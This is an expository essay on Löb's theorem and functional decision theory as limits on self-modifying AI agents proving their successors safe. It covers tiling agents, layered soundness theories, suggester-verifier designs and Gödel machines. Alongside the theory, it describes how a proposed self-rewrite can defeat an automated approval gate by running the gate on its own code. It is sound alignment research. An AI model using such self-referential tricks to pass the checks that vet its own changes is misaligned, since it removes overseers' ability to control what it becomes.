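# Löb's Theorem and Functional Decision Theory as Constraints on Safe Self-Modifying Agents

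## The problem: an agent that builds its own successor

A self-modifying agent is a program that works towards a goal and can rewrite its own code. Before it installs a new version of itself, it has to determine whether that version will serve the goal at least as well as the old one, using only the old version's reasoning abilities. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is relevant to this decision because it limits what a reasoner can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Functional decision theory, a proposal about how to choose between actions, is relevant to whether an agent would want to keep its current rule for choosing.

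A version of this decision already arises in software. Agents that run on large language models now propose changes to their own code and prompts, and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects each change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no gate that always reaches a verdict can be both reliable (it never accepts a change that is no improvement) and non-conservative (it never rejects a real improvement). In their proof, the old version prints 0 where the desired output is 1, and a proposer writes a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then prints 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either approves a candidate that still prints 0, which is no improvement, or rejects one that prints 1, which is.

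The result leaves room for a gate that gives up one of the two aims. A gate that rejects every change is perfectly reliable but useless. The agents in the formal work on self-modification approve a change only when they can prove it acceptable, and they accept missing some good ones. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes working software that follows this pattern. A person or a language model proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker examines the proof. In one example, the system being changed is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The checker admits a change that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that the expression (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, because the change comes with a proof that it preserves existing behaviour. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The checker's own standards can also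 be changed, but only through another checker one level up, which an agent that rewrites all of itself does not have.

### Rewriting oneself and building another

Rewriting a program can be thought of as building one. The present program acts, and afterwards some program is running, which may or may not resemble the first. Whether it runs on the same machine or under the same name makes little difference to the reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on. It argues that such an agent's future self is one more part of its environment, and that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares its goals and making sure that its own goals stay the same. "Successor" therefore refers here to both a separate agent that an agent builds and the agent's own later version.

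Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build this view into a formal model. In their model, an action determines both what the agent does outwardly and what state it will be in afterwards. Leaving its code unchanged is therefore one choice of successor, which the agent can compare, using the same tools, with a radical redesign that spreads it over many computers. The drawback is that the agent has to convince itself that its future versions will go on maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability). Older models, such as Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, simply assume this.

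Running a proposed successor in a simulation and watching what it does may work for a small patch, but it fails for the successors most worth building, the ones that are cleverer than the agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group behind much of this research, gave the reason in *New report* (2015), its announcement of a technical report on the subject. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A trial run can cover some situations, but the agent wants the successor for how it will handle the others it meets.

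So the agent needs to trust its successor without predicting its actions, a requirement called the Vingean principle. People do something similar every day. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city does not plan every step, and leaves the rest to their future self. The driver relies on a general belief about their own competence. An agent that wants more than a hopeful belief needs a general argument that covers whatever the successor does.

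### Two questions about a successor

Suppose an agent builds a successor that acts only on conclusions it has proved. To trust the successor's reasoning, the agent needs grounds for believing that those conclusions will be true. If the successor proves things the same way the agent does, the agent is in effect vouching for its own method. Löb's theorem bears on whether the agent can justify that trust.

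The other question is whether the agent's decision rule favours keeping that rule. A successor might reason without error and still not be the one the agent would choose to install. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who can foresee how each victim will respond and threatens only those who will pay. Under the two standard theories of rational choice, an agent pays once the threat has arrived, because paying is then cheaper than refusing. Before the threat, however, the same agent would pay to bind itself to refuse. If it had access to its own code, it would do better to install a successor that refuses. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) argues that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. Under functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of its own decision function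 would yield the best outcome, given that the output is the same everywhere that function is computed, including in the blackmailer's forecast. Such an agent refuses to pay without having to bind itself first.

Answering either question leaves the other open. An agent might see no reason to change its decision rule and still have no proof that a successor's reasoning is reliable. Or it might fully trust the successor's proofs while its own rule favors a successor that chooses differently than it does. Demski and Garrabrant list the two problems separately, as "decision theory" and "robust delegation", but warn that they are entangled.

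Löb (1955) proved his theorem in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied it to agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. They called such designs "tiling" because the design repeats like a tile across a floor. Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory in 2017. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched the first tiling theorems for updateless agents, which choose their response to an observation using the beliefs they held before the observation.

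### Theories, proofs and numbers

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The last statement in a proof is a theorem. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. The set theories ZF and ZFC are much stronger, and ZFC is enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

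A program can check a proof line by line, even though finding the proof can take genius. This makes proof an attractive model of reasoning that a machine could trust, because only the checker has to be correct, no matter what found the proof. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as a starting point for two reasons. It suits questions about source code, and an agent that wanted very high confidence in some property of its successor's code would probably use some kind of formal logic.

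A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, just as a witness can tell a consistent story that is false.

How can a theory about numbers deal with proofs at all? Kurt Gödel found the way in 1931, by giving every symbol a number and packing strings of symbols into single numbers. Let the symbol 0 have code 1 and the symbol = have code 2. Using the primes 2, 3 and 5 to mark first, second and third place, one can code the formula 0 = 0 as

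2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.

Factoring 90 into primes gives the formula back. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way, though a much larger one. The statement "m is the number of a proof of the formula with number n" then expresses a relation between two numbers, which a calculation can decide and PA can express. Computer programs are also strings of symbols. Moser and colleagues represent each agent by the number of its program, so a theory of arithmetic can also describe what an agent will do.

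For any formula φ, □φ (the "provability box") abbreviates the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of φ. When it matters which theory the proof belongs to, we add a subscript, as in □<sub>PA</sub>φ. This coding also allows a formula that expresses its own provability, and Löb was trying to determine whether that formula has a proof.

Three things are easy to run together here:

- φ is a statement about its own subject, for instance that a certain pair of numbers has the product 12.
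- □φ is a statement about proofs. It is true if a proof of φ exists in the theory.
- □φ → φ links the two: if φ is provable, then φ.

The last of these can be true when the other two are false. Let φ be 0 = 1. This is false, and a consistent theory cannot prove it, so □φ is false too. But □φ → φ is then true, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this instance amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, because in standard logic a contradiction lets one prove anything, including 0 = 1.

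Soundness requires □φ → φ for every formula φ, not only that one instance. This collection is called the soundness schema. No single formula of arithmetic can replace it by meaning "everything provable is true", because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own formulas, as Alfred Tarski proved.

The difference between consistency and soundness matters in practice for an agent. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom produces a theory that is consistent but unsound. An agent that relied on this theory would conclude that a program searching for a contradiction in PA must eventually halt, and would wait forever for it to do so.

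### A limited sense of "safe"

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this work, which a toy problem illustrates. The goal is to make two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, contain numbers with sum 8 and product 12. Success pays $20. Leaving the registers untouched pays $0, and any other result costs $1,000.

An agent that has not worked out that the answer is 2 and 6 could guess. A guess that is right with probability p is worth 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which beats doing nothing only if p is above roughly 98 percent. The agents in the formal work follow a stricter rule. They would write a pair of numbers to these registers only if they had a proof that the pair meets both conditions, and would otherwise do nothing. If their proofs are reliable, the outcome is always either the goal or the harmless default, which is all that "safe" means here.

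Fallenstein and Soares give the general pattern. Their agent has a fallback action, for which they suggest "do nothing", and a clever but not fully trusted component that proposes alternatives. The agent takes a proposal only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. This guarantees little. An agent that never writes anything in the registers counts as safe, and so does one with a dreadful goal, provided that it reaches the goal or does nothing. The scheme also depends on the fallback being harmless, which is more plausible when the agent controls two registers than when it controls a power station.

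Now suppose the agent builds a successor to fill the registers. The agent does not know which numbers the successor will write, but that alone is not necessarily a problem. The numbers can be entered as 2 and 6 or as 6 and 2, and the agent might be able to show that the successor will write one of these pairs without knowing which. If the successor only solves the equation x² − 8x + 12 = 0, reading its code could be enough to show this.

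The more useful successor finds its own proofs and writes a pair only after proving that the pair is right. Let φ be the statement that the pair has sum 8 and product 12. The agent can show from the successor's code only that if the successor writes the pair, then a proof of φ exists (□φ). But the $20 depends on whether φ is true. To infer φ from □φ, the agent needs □φ → φ for the theory the successor uses in its proofs, and it needs the same implication for every other statement on which the successor might act.

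## What Löb's theorem says and how it is proved

If the successor uses the same theory as the agent, the agent has to prove □φ → φ about its own theory, and Löb showed that it can do so only where the implication is of no use. Let T be PA, or a stronger theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and let □ refer to proofs in T. Löb's theorem is:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that T already proves. One might expect T to prove it for every φ, since it seems to mean only that a proof of φ can be trusted. When T does prove φ, the implication is trivial, because T then also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", just as it proves "if 7 is even, then φ".

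The theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that a consistent T cannot prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H (the double arrow means "if and only if"). By Löb's theorem it does, because T proves □H → H, which is one half of the equivalence. The equivalence alone seems to allow either answer, since H would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none.

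### Three conditions and a self-referential sentence

The only facts about □ that the proof needs are the three derivability conditions. Löb simplified them from a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*).

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. The proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
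- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one can write them one after the other and add ψ as the last line. T can carry out this argument about code numbers.
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 turned into a theorem of T. It takes much more work, because T has to prove in general what D1 only needs case by case. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the argument for PA at about a dozen tedious pages.

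The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", so the proof uses code numbers to refer to formulas and sentences. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a construction that, in the simplest case, starts with a formula containing one blank and fills the blank with the formula's own code number. The result is a sentence with its own code number. The function e maps the formula's code number to the sentence's code number.

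Let F be any property of numbers that T can express, and let β be the formula "e(...) has property F", where the dots mark the blank. Filling the blank with β's own code number gives a sentence equivalent to "e(the code number of β) has property F". By the definition of e, e(the code number of β) is the code number of the sentence we just formed. So that sentence is true exactly when its own code number has property F, and T can prove this equivalence.

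In Löb's proof, F is the property of being the number of a sentence whose provability would imply φ. This gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ ("if L is provable, then φ").

### The proof, line by line

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is how we built L.
2. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has proved line 2, so by D1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
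4. □L → □(□L → φ). By D2, if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then φ".
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). By D2 again, if L is provable, and it is provable that L is provable, then φ is provable.
6. □L → □□L. This is D3: if L is provable, it is provable that L is provable.
7. □L → □φ. Lines 5 and 6 together give: if L is provable, then φ is provable.
8. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
9. □L → φ. From lines 7 and 8, if L is provable, then φ.
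10. L. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
11. □L. T has just proved L, so by D1 it proves that L is provable.
12. φ. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines hold for any φ at all, true or false. The assumption enters at line 8 and nowhere else.

T can also prove the theorem about itself, in what is known as its internal form:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The derivation applies Löb's theorem to the internal form itself, here called S. Suppose that S and □φ → φ are both provable. By D3, □(□φ → φ) is also provable. This is the antecedent of S, so D2 gives □□φ. Since □φ → φ is provable, D2 then gives □φ. All of this reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem T proves S. An agent that reasons in T can therefore derive this limit on its own proofs.

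### Santa Claus and Gödel's second theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove any claim, such as that Santa Claus exists. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose C is true. Then it follows from C that if C is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that C is true, he exists. So we have shown that if C is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is C itself, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

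L uses "provable" where C uses "true", and this change is enough to remove the paradox. The Santa Claus argument freely infers that a sentence is true from the sentence itself, and the sentence from its truth. In the proof of Löb's theorem, D1 lets us infer that a sentence is provable once we have proved it, but the step from □φ back to φ is line 8, which we have only by assumption.

Suppose that T is sound and φ is 0 = 1. Line 7 still holds, so if T proved L, it would also prove 0 = 1. Since T is sound, it cannot prove 0 = 1, and so it cannot prove L. The conditional "if L is provable, then 0 = 1" is therefore true, because its first half is false. L is equivalent to this conditional, so L is true but unprovable in T, and no contradiction follows.

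If T could define truth for its own sentences, the paradox would return. The truth predicate would satisfy D1 to D3, and T would prove "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem T would prove everything. This is another way to prove Tarski's result that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so that □⊥ → ⊥ means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem with ⊥ as φ, if T proves that T is consistent, then T proves ⊥. So no consistent T proves its own consistency. Gödel announced this result, with an outline of a proof, at the end of his 1931 paper. Löb's theorem extends it from one instance of the soundness schema to every instance □φ → φ in which T does not prove φ.

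In *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, Raymond Smullyan rejects as nonsense the popular claim that arithmetic's inability to prove its own consistency means we can never know it to be consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be no more reassuring than a person's claim that they always tell the truth. The problem for an agent is more practical, because it cannot in general use □φ → φ as a step in reasoning about what its successor will do.

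### What an agent may still conclude

Löb's theorem does not affect most ordinary uses of proof. For example, if an agent that reasons in T is given a proof of φ in T and checks every line, it has now proved φ itself. It can act on φ without asserting that proofs in T are reliable in general.

An agent that has proved □φ but has no proof of φ can still find one if T is sound. Soundness makes □φ true, so a proof of φ exists, and a search through all possible proofs will eventually find it, though this may take a very long time. But until the agent has a proof of φ, it cannot in general assert that φ is true if it is provable.

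To see why, let φ be a false sentence of arithmetic that nobody has yet recognised as false. For example, φ might state that a certain program runs forever, when the program in fact halts after more steps than anyone has tried. Someone who doesn't know whether φ is true might still accept that if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true. If T proved that conditional, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove φ, which is false.

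The remark is still true if T is sound, because then φ has no proof. Löb's theorem restricts which instances of □φ → φ a theory can prove, not which instances are true. In 2016, Critch illustrated this by supposing that the Riemann hypothesis is false but we don't know it, though any other open question would work as an example.

### Believers in place of theories

The twelve lines do not depend on what □ means. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the formula "x is the number of a sentence" also satisfies D1 to D3, although it has nothing to do with proof. The theorem applies to anything that meets the three conditions in a language with sentences like L. *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) drew the parallel between systems that prove statements and logicians who believe them.

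*Forever Undecided* sorts such logicians by how much they believe about their own beliefs. A "type 4" reasoner believes every tautology of propositional logic, and believes q whenever he believes both p and "if p, then q". Whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it. He believes that he has these last two habits. These properties correspond to D1, D2 and D3. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, he believes "if I believe p, then p is true", and modest if he believes this only for the p he already believes. Löb's theorem then becomes the statement that a type 4 reasoner is modest, provided he has a sentence like L for each p.

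In one of the puzzles, such a reasoner visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. He hopes to cure his rheumatism in the island's baths. His trusted doctor has told him that the cure will work if he believes it will. He sees no reason to think he will ever believe it, until a native tells him, "If you ever believe I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

The native's remark corresponds to L. The reasoner argues as follows. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that the cure will work. My doctor says that if I believe it will work, it will. So if I ever believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight. I now believe he is a knight, so the cure will work.

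If the doctor was right, the belief makes itself true. If rheumatism does not respond to belief, the reasoner has argued himself into a false hope, and his only mistake was to accept "if I believe it, it is true" about this one belief. A conceited reasoner accepts it about every belief, so if he is of type 4 and has a sentence like L for each p, he ends up believing everything.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) found the same problem in the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists commonly use to model knowledge and belief. S4 and S5 are logics of knowledge. In both, whatever an agent knows is true (the truth axiom), and an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ (positive introspection). In S5, an agent that does not know φ also knows that it does not know φ. KD45 is a logic of belief. It replaces the truth axiom with the weaker requirement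 that an agent never believe a contradiction, and it includes the corresponding introspection principles for belief.

S4, S5 and KD45 all satisfy D1 and D2, and their positive introspection axiom is D3, so Löb's theorem holds in each once self-referential sentences are added. In S4 and S5, the agent knows the truth axiom, "if I know φ, then φ", for every φ. By Löb's theorem it then knows every φ, including the false ones, which contradicts the truth axiom. In KD45, the agent believes that it does not believe any contradiction, so by the argument of Gödel's second theorem it believes a contradiction.

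A defender of these logics could exclude self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people reason about such sentences all the time, and that game theory depends on one of them, since its notion of common knowledge amounts to a sentence of the form "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". A defender could also object that knowledge is not provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misguided to compare the strength of the two, because the truth axiom is central to many logics of knowledge but absent from provability logic. That is a fair warning against treating PA as a picture of the mind. Ahrenbach's derivation, however, uses only the axioms that the logics already contain, together with a self-referential sentence, and never identifies knowledge with proof.

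Ahrenbach's own two logics drop both kinds of introspection. They keep the truth axiom for knowledge and consistency for belief, and each adds a condition on when an agent may believe something. Under "reasonable belief", the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. Under "supported belief", which is weaker, the agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach considers this more realistic for agents with incomplete information. Without introspection, however, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. This is a considerable loss for an agent that needs to reason about its own future conclusions.

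The loss is not enough to restore consistency either. Both logics keep the rule that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know G. This is equivalent to G, so G is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. The contradiction does not depend on introspection. *Forever Undecided* makes this point about a native who says, "You will never know that I am a knight." Ahrenbach's logics block the derivation of Löb's theorem, but they are still inconsistent if they admit G. This argument does not apply to belief, because neither logic requires beliefs to be true.

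In *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, Perlis (1986) warned that the usual modal logics are no more secure than their rivals once self-reference is allowed, but held that there are remedies. One solution is for everything the agent knows to be true without the agent knowing that everything it knows is true. If PA is sound, it meets this condition, because everything it proves is true but it does not prove that everything it proves is true.

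Smullyan concedes that his reasoners are highly idealised. Nobody believes all the logical consequences of what they believe, and since there are infinitely many tautologies, believing them all would take something like immortality. He asks us to imagine a reasoner programmed to reach each one sooner or later, which describes a theorem-proving program better than a person. The proof of Löb's theorem needs very little of this idealisation, because a reasoner only has to get through a dozen lines. Critch also proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

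The objection is stronger as a claim about what people can refuse to believe. A visitor to the island who foresaw a contradiction could reasonably doubt that every native is a knight or a knave. People also hold many beliefs with less than certainty, and the probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem fails. An agent that accepts whatever T proves cannot similarly reject the equivalence between L and "if L is provable, then φ", because that equivalence is a theorem of T.

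## Why an agent cannot prove an equal successor safe

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 model, a parent agent and a child agent follow the same rule, which allows an action only if the agent has proved that the result will be either the goal or the harmless default. Building the child is an action, so the parent must first prove that whatever the child does will end in the goal or the default. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), the most straightforward way of setting this up produces a "Gödelian difficulty", which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle.

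### The parent's argument

The two registers from the earlier toy problem illustrate the difficulty. The parent proves statements in a theory T. The child uses a theory T′, which may be the same as T, and writes a pair only after proving in T′ that the pair is right. Let R(x, y) stand for "x and y have sum 8 and product 12". The parent might try to argue as follows, for any numbers x and y.

1. If the child writes nothing, the registers stay as they are, which is the default.
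2. If the child writes x and y, then T′ proves R(x, y).
3. If T′ proves R(x, y), then R(x, y) is true.
4. If the child writes x and y, then R(x, y) is true, so the registers hold a correct pair.
5. Whatever the child does, the result is the default or the goal.

The parent gets lines 1 and 2 by reading the child's code, which contains a proof checker and lets nothing reach the registers without passing it. Lines 4 and 5 follow from the earlier lines by ordinary logic. Line 3 is the soundness schema for T′, applied to R. The parent cannot get it by reading the child's code, because the code determines which proofs the child will accept but not whether their conclusions are true.

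Now suppose that T′ is the same theory as T, and take the pair 5 and 5. Line 3 becomes the statement that if T proves that 5 and 5 have sum 8 and product 12, then they do. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if it proves that 5 and 5 have sum 8 and product 12. A consistent T cannot prove that, because it proves that 5 plus 5 is 10. So the parent cannot prove that its child will never find a proof that 5 plus 5 is 8.

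The parent has no evidence against the child. If T is sound, the faulty proof does not exist and the child is safe. But the parent's rule requires a proof of this, and a wrong pair costs $1,000, so the parent does not build the child.

A successor with a stronger theory is no easier to approve. If the agent's theory T can prove that the successor's theory T′ proves everything T does, then a proof in T that T′ is sound would also prove T sound, which Löb's theorem rules out if T is consistent.

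### Speaking of every action at once

The parent needs line 3 for every pair only because it does not know which pair the child will write. If it knew that the child would write 2 and 6, it could add and multiply the numbers itself instead of trusting a proof. Löb's theorem allows this case because T proves R(2, 6), and therefore also proves "if R(2, 6) is provable, then it is true."

The obstacle also disappears if T′ is T and the parent can check the child's proof before the child acts, because the parent then has its own proof of the conclusion.

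A child with limited memory can only find proofs up to some length, so the parent could in principle go through them all in advance and confirm that none leads to a wrong pair. This too would get around Löb's theorem, but the parent would have to do the work it built the child to do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement on the model and called it the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter-than-human agent will do. For example, a chess spectator who can't predict any of a grandmaster's moves can still be confident that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. In a logical model, the parent's confidence in its child has to take the same general form. The parent may prove statements that begin "for every action, if the child takes it, then ...", but its argument may not depend on working out which action the child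 will take.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a "smart" military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Existing methods of program verification could check whether the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying the general by working out what it would do in every situation is hopeless.

The parent could use a cleverer child only to find proofs, and check each one itself. The software that Amin describes works this way, with a small trusted checker. This is less useful if the child has to act on another planet, or faster than the parent can read the proofs.

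It also does not settle how an agent should handle rewriting itself, because the old version is no longer there to check anything afterwards. Even if the agent kept its checker and replaced only the part that searches for proofs, the new version would act on whatever the checker accepted, and the current agent would need line 3 to prove that this is safe. An agent that changes nothing has the same problem. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone is also a choice of successor, and the agent has no general proof that its own future actions will be safe.

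### Seven rewrites

Since the child's theory cannot be as strong as the parent's, an obvious move is to make it weaker. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ZFC. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> with an added layer of soundness, which consists of the following axiom for every property φ that the theory can express:

for every number n, if T<sub>0</sub> proves φ(n), then φ(n).

T<sub>2</sub> adds the same layer for T<sub>1</sub>, and so on up to T<sub>7</sub>. A parent that reasons in T<sub>7</sub> can then approve a child that reasons in T<sub>6</sub>, because line 3 is now one of the parent's axioms. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since it concerns a theory's claims about its own proofs. The child can build a successor that uses T<sub>5</sub>, and the sequence continues down to T<sub>0</sub>, which has no added layers. Fallenstein and Soares work through this example and count seven rewrites before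 the argument no longer applies.

The layered theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove that one exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

But each child can prove less than its parent, as the hydra game shows for the case where T<sub>0</sub> is PA. A hydra is a tree whose outermost tips are its heads. A player cuts off one head per turn, and the hydra grows new branches in response, more of them as the game goes on. The hydra always dies eventually, no matter which heads the player cuts. For any particular height, PA can prove this about all hydras of that height, but it cannot prove it for all heights together. PA with one added layer can, because PA proves that a proof exists for each height, and the added layer allows the inference that the claim is true for every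 height. So a parent with one layer can prove that every hydra dies, but the child it is allowed to build cannot.

Even if the parent starts with infinitely many layers, its descendants eventually run out of rewrites. The ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers, with ω coming after all of them, then ω + 1, and so on. The theory T<sub>ω</sub> contains the axioms of every T<sub>n</sub> with finite n, so a parent that uses T<sub>ω</sub> can approve a child at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it chooses T<sub>1,000,000</sub>, its descendants have a million rewrites left. A parent at ω + 1 can build a child at ω, but that child then has to choose a finite level for its own successor.

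Starting at a higher ordinal only postpones the choice, because every descending chain of ordinals is finite. Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, but an endless descending chain would have none, since each ordinal in it would be followed by a smaller one.

An agent that reconsiders its code once a second would use up a million rewrites in under twelve days. It could choose a far larger number, and then running out would hardly be a practical worry. An agent that runs a power station would also rarely need theorems about hydras. But however many layers they have, two copies of the same agent at the same level cannot approve each other.

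*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues instead that the agent should simply believe in its own soundness, as people do, without trying to prove it. Whether a proof's conclusion is true depends on what its symbols refer to, and a formal system does not determine that. An agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that they give it information about the world. On this view, the belief is outside the agent's logic, L, and applies equally to anyone else's proofs in L.

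A commenter objected that this amounts to a new system, made up of L and the belief that L is sound. An agent with this system can trust a child that acts only on proofs in L, but not one that also acts on the extra belief, as the agent itself does. The essay's author replied that the parent needs the child's proofs in L to be sound, but doesn't need the child to believe that they are. This is correct for one generation. A child that acts only on proofs in L cannot approve a child of its own, so the extra belief allows exactly one rewrite, just like the step from T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>0</sub>.

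### What a better design would have to do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for a design that solves the problem. One is indefinite tiling, which means an agent should be able to approve a successor of its own design, which approves another, and so on without losing proof strength. The agent that starts with T<sub>7</sub> doesn't meet this requirement because it fails after seven steps.

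Another is coherent quantified belief, which means that if an agent knows it would accept φ(n) for any number n it looked at, it should also accept "φ(n) for every n". PA fails this requirement because it proves that there is a proof for each height of hydra, but not that all hydras die. The parent in the register example fails in the same way. It would accept any pair that the child proved right once it had seen the proof, but it can't accept in advance that every pair the child proves right will be right.

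Reflective trust concerns the agent's own reasoning at other times. Suppose an agent proves that a valve is safe to open, stores the conclusion, and deletes the proof to free up memory. The next day it finds its note. It can show that it only writes such notes after finding a proof, so it knows that a proof exists. A person would then open the valve, but the agent has to find the proof again before it can conclude that the valve is safe.

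The last requirement, naturalistic trust, is that the agent treat itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the physical world. If two identical computers run the same theorem prover and one displays a result, the agent on the other should be able to learn from that result by understanding how the machine works, as people do with a pocket calculator. Its grounds for trust should not depend on which computer it is running on.

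### Gödel machines

The rule "goal or default" is crude, and a more flexible design might avoid the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares replace the rule with expected utility. Their suggester-verifier design is the scheme with a fallback action from the first section. An untrusted suggester proposes an action, and a verifier allows it only with a valid proof in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback.

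A human designer can justify this by considering two cases. If the agent takes the fallback, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it does anything else, T proves that the action is at least as good, and what T proves is true.

Suppose the proposed action is to install a successor of the same design with a better suggester. The agent can assign a probability to each observation the successor might make, and to the possibility that something interferes with the successor's workings. It needs to know that the action will install the successor, and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own. It then tries to repeat the designer's reasoning about the successor, but cannot justify the step "what T proves is true".

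Löb's theorem again implies that if T could prove that step for every action available to the successor, it would also prove that every one of those actions is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If the fallback is "do nothing", T would prove that wrecking the power station is at least as good as leaving it alone.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the same problem affects a much better-known proposal, the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003) described it in *Gödel Machines* as a program that runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. The program's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The machine searches for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now has higher utility than continuing to run the present code. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the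 software, including the proof search.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. This is because a machine that keeps its present code continues to search, so the value of keeping the code already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. A rewrite that provably beats keeping the present code therefore also beats waiting for a better one.

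People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful with all later ones taken into account. That is right, but it also makes the proof very hard to obtain. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. To turn itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it has to rule out that the new machine will adopt a terrible rewrite because of a faulty proof. This would require proving that its own axioms are consistent.

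The option of leaving itself unchanged also causes trouble for the agent. If its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged agent could prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. The agent cannot rule this out, so according to Fallenstein and Soares it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

None of this refutes Schmidhuber's theorem, which is about the rewrites the machine makes and doesn't promise that it will make any. He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and adds that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong in this case, because a person who has good reason to think the axioms sound can approve a rewrite on that basis, while the machine, which has the same axioms, cannot.

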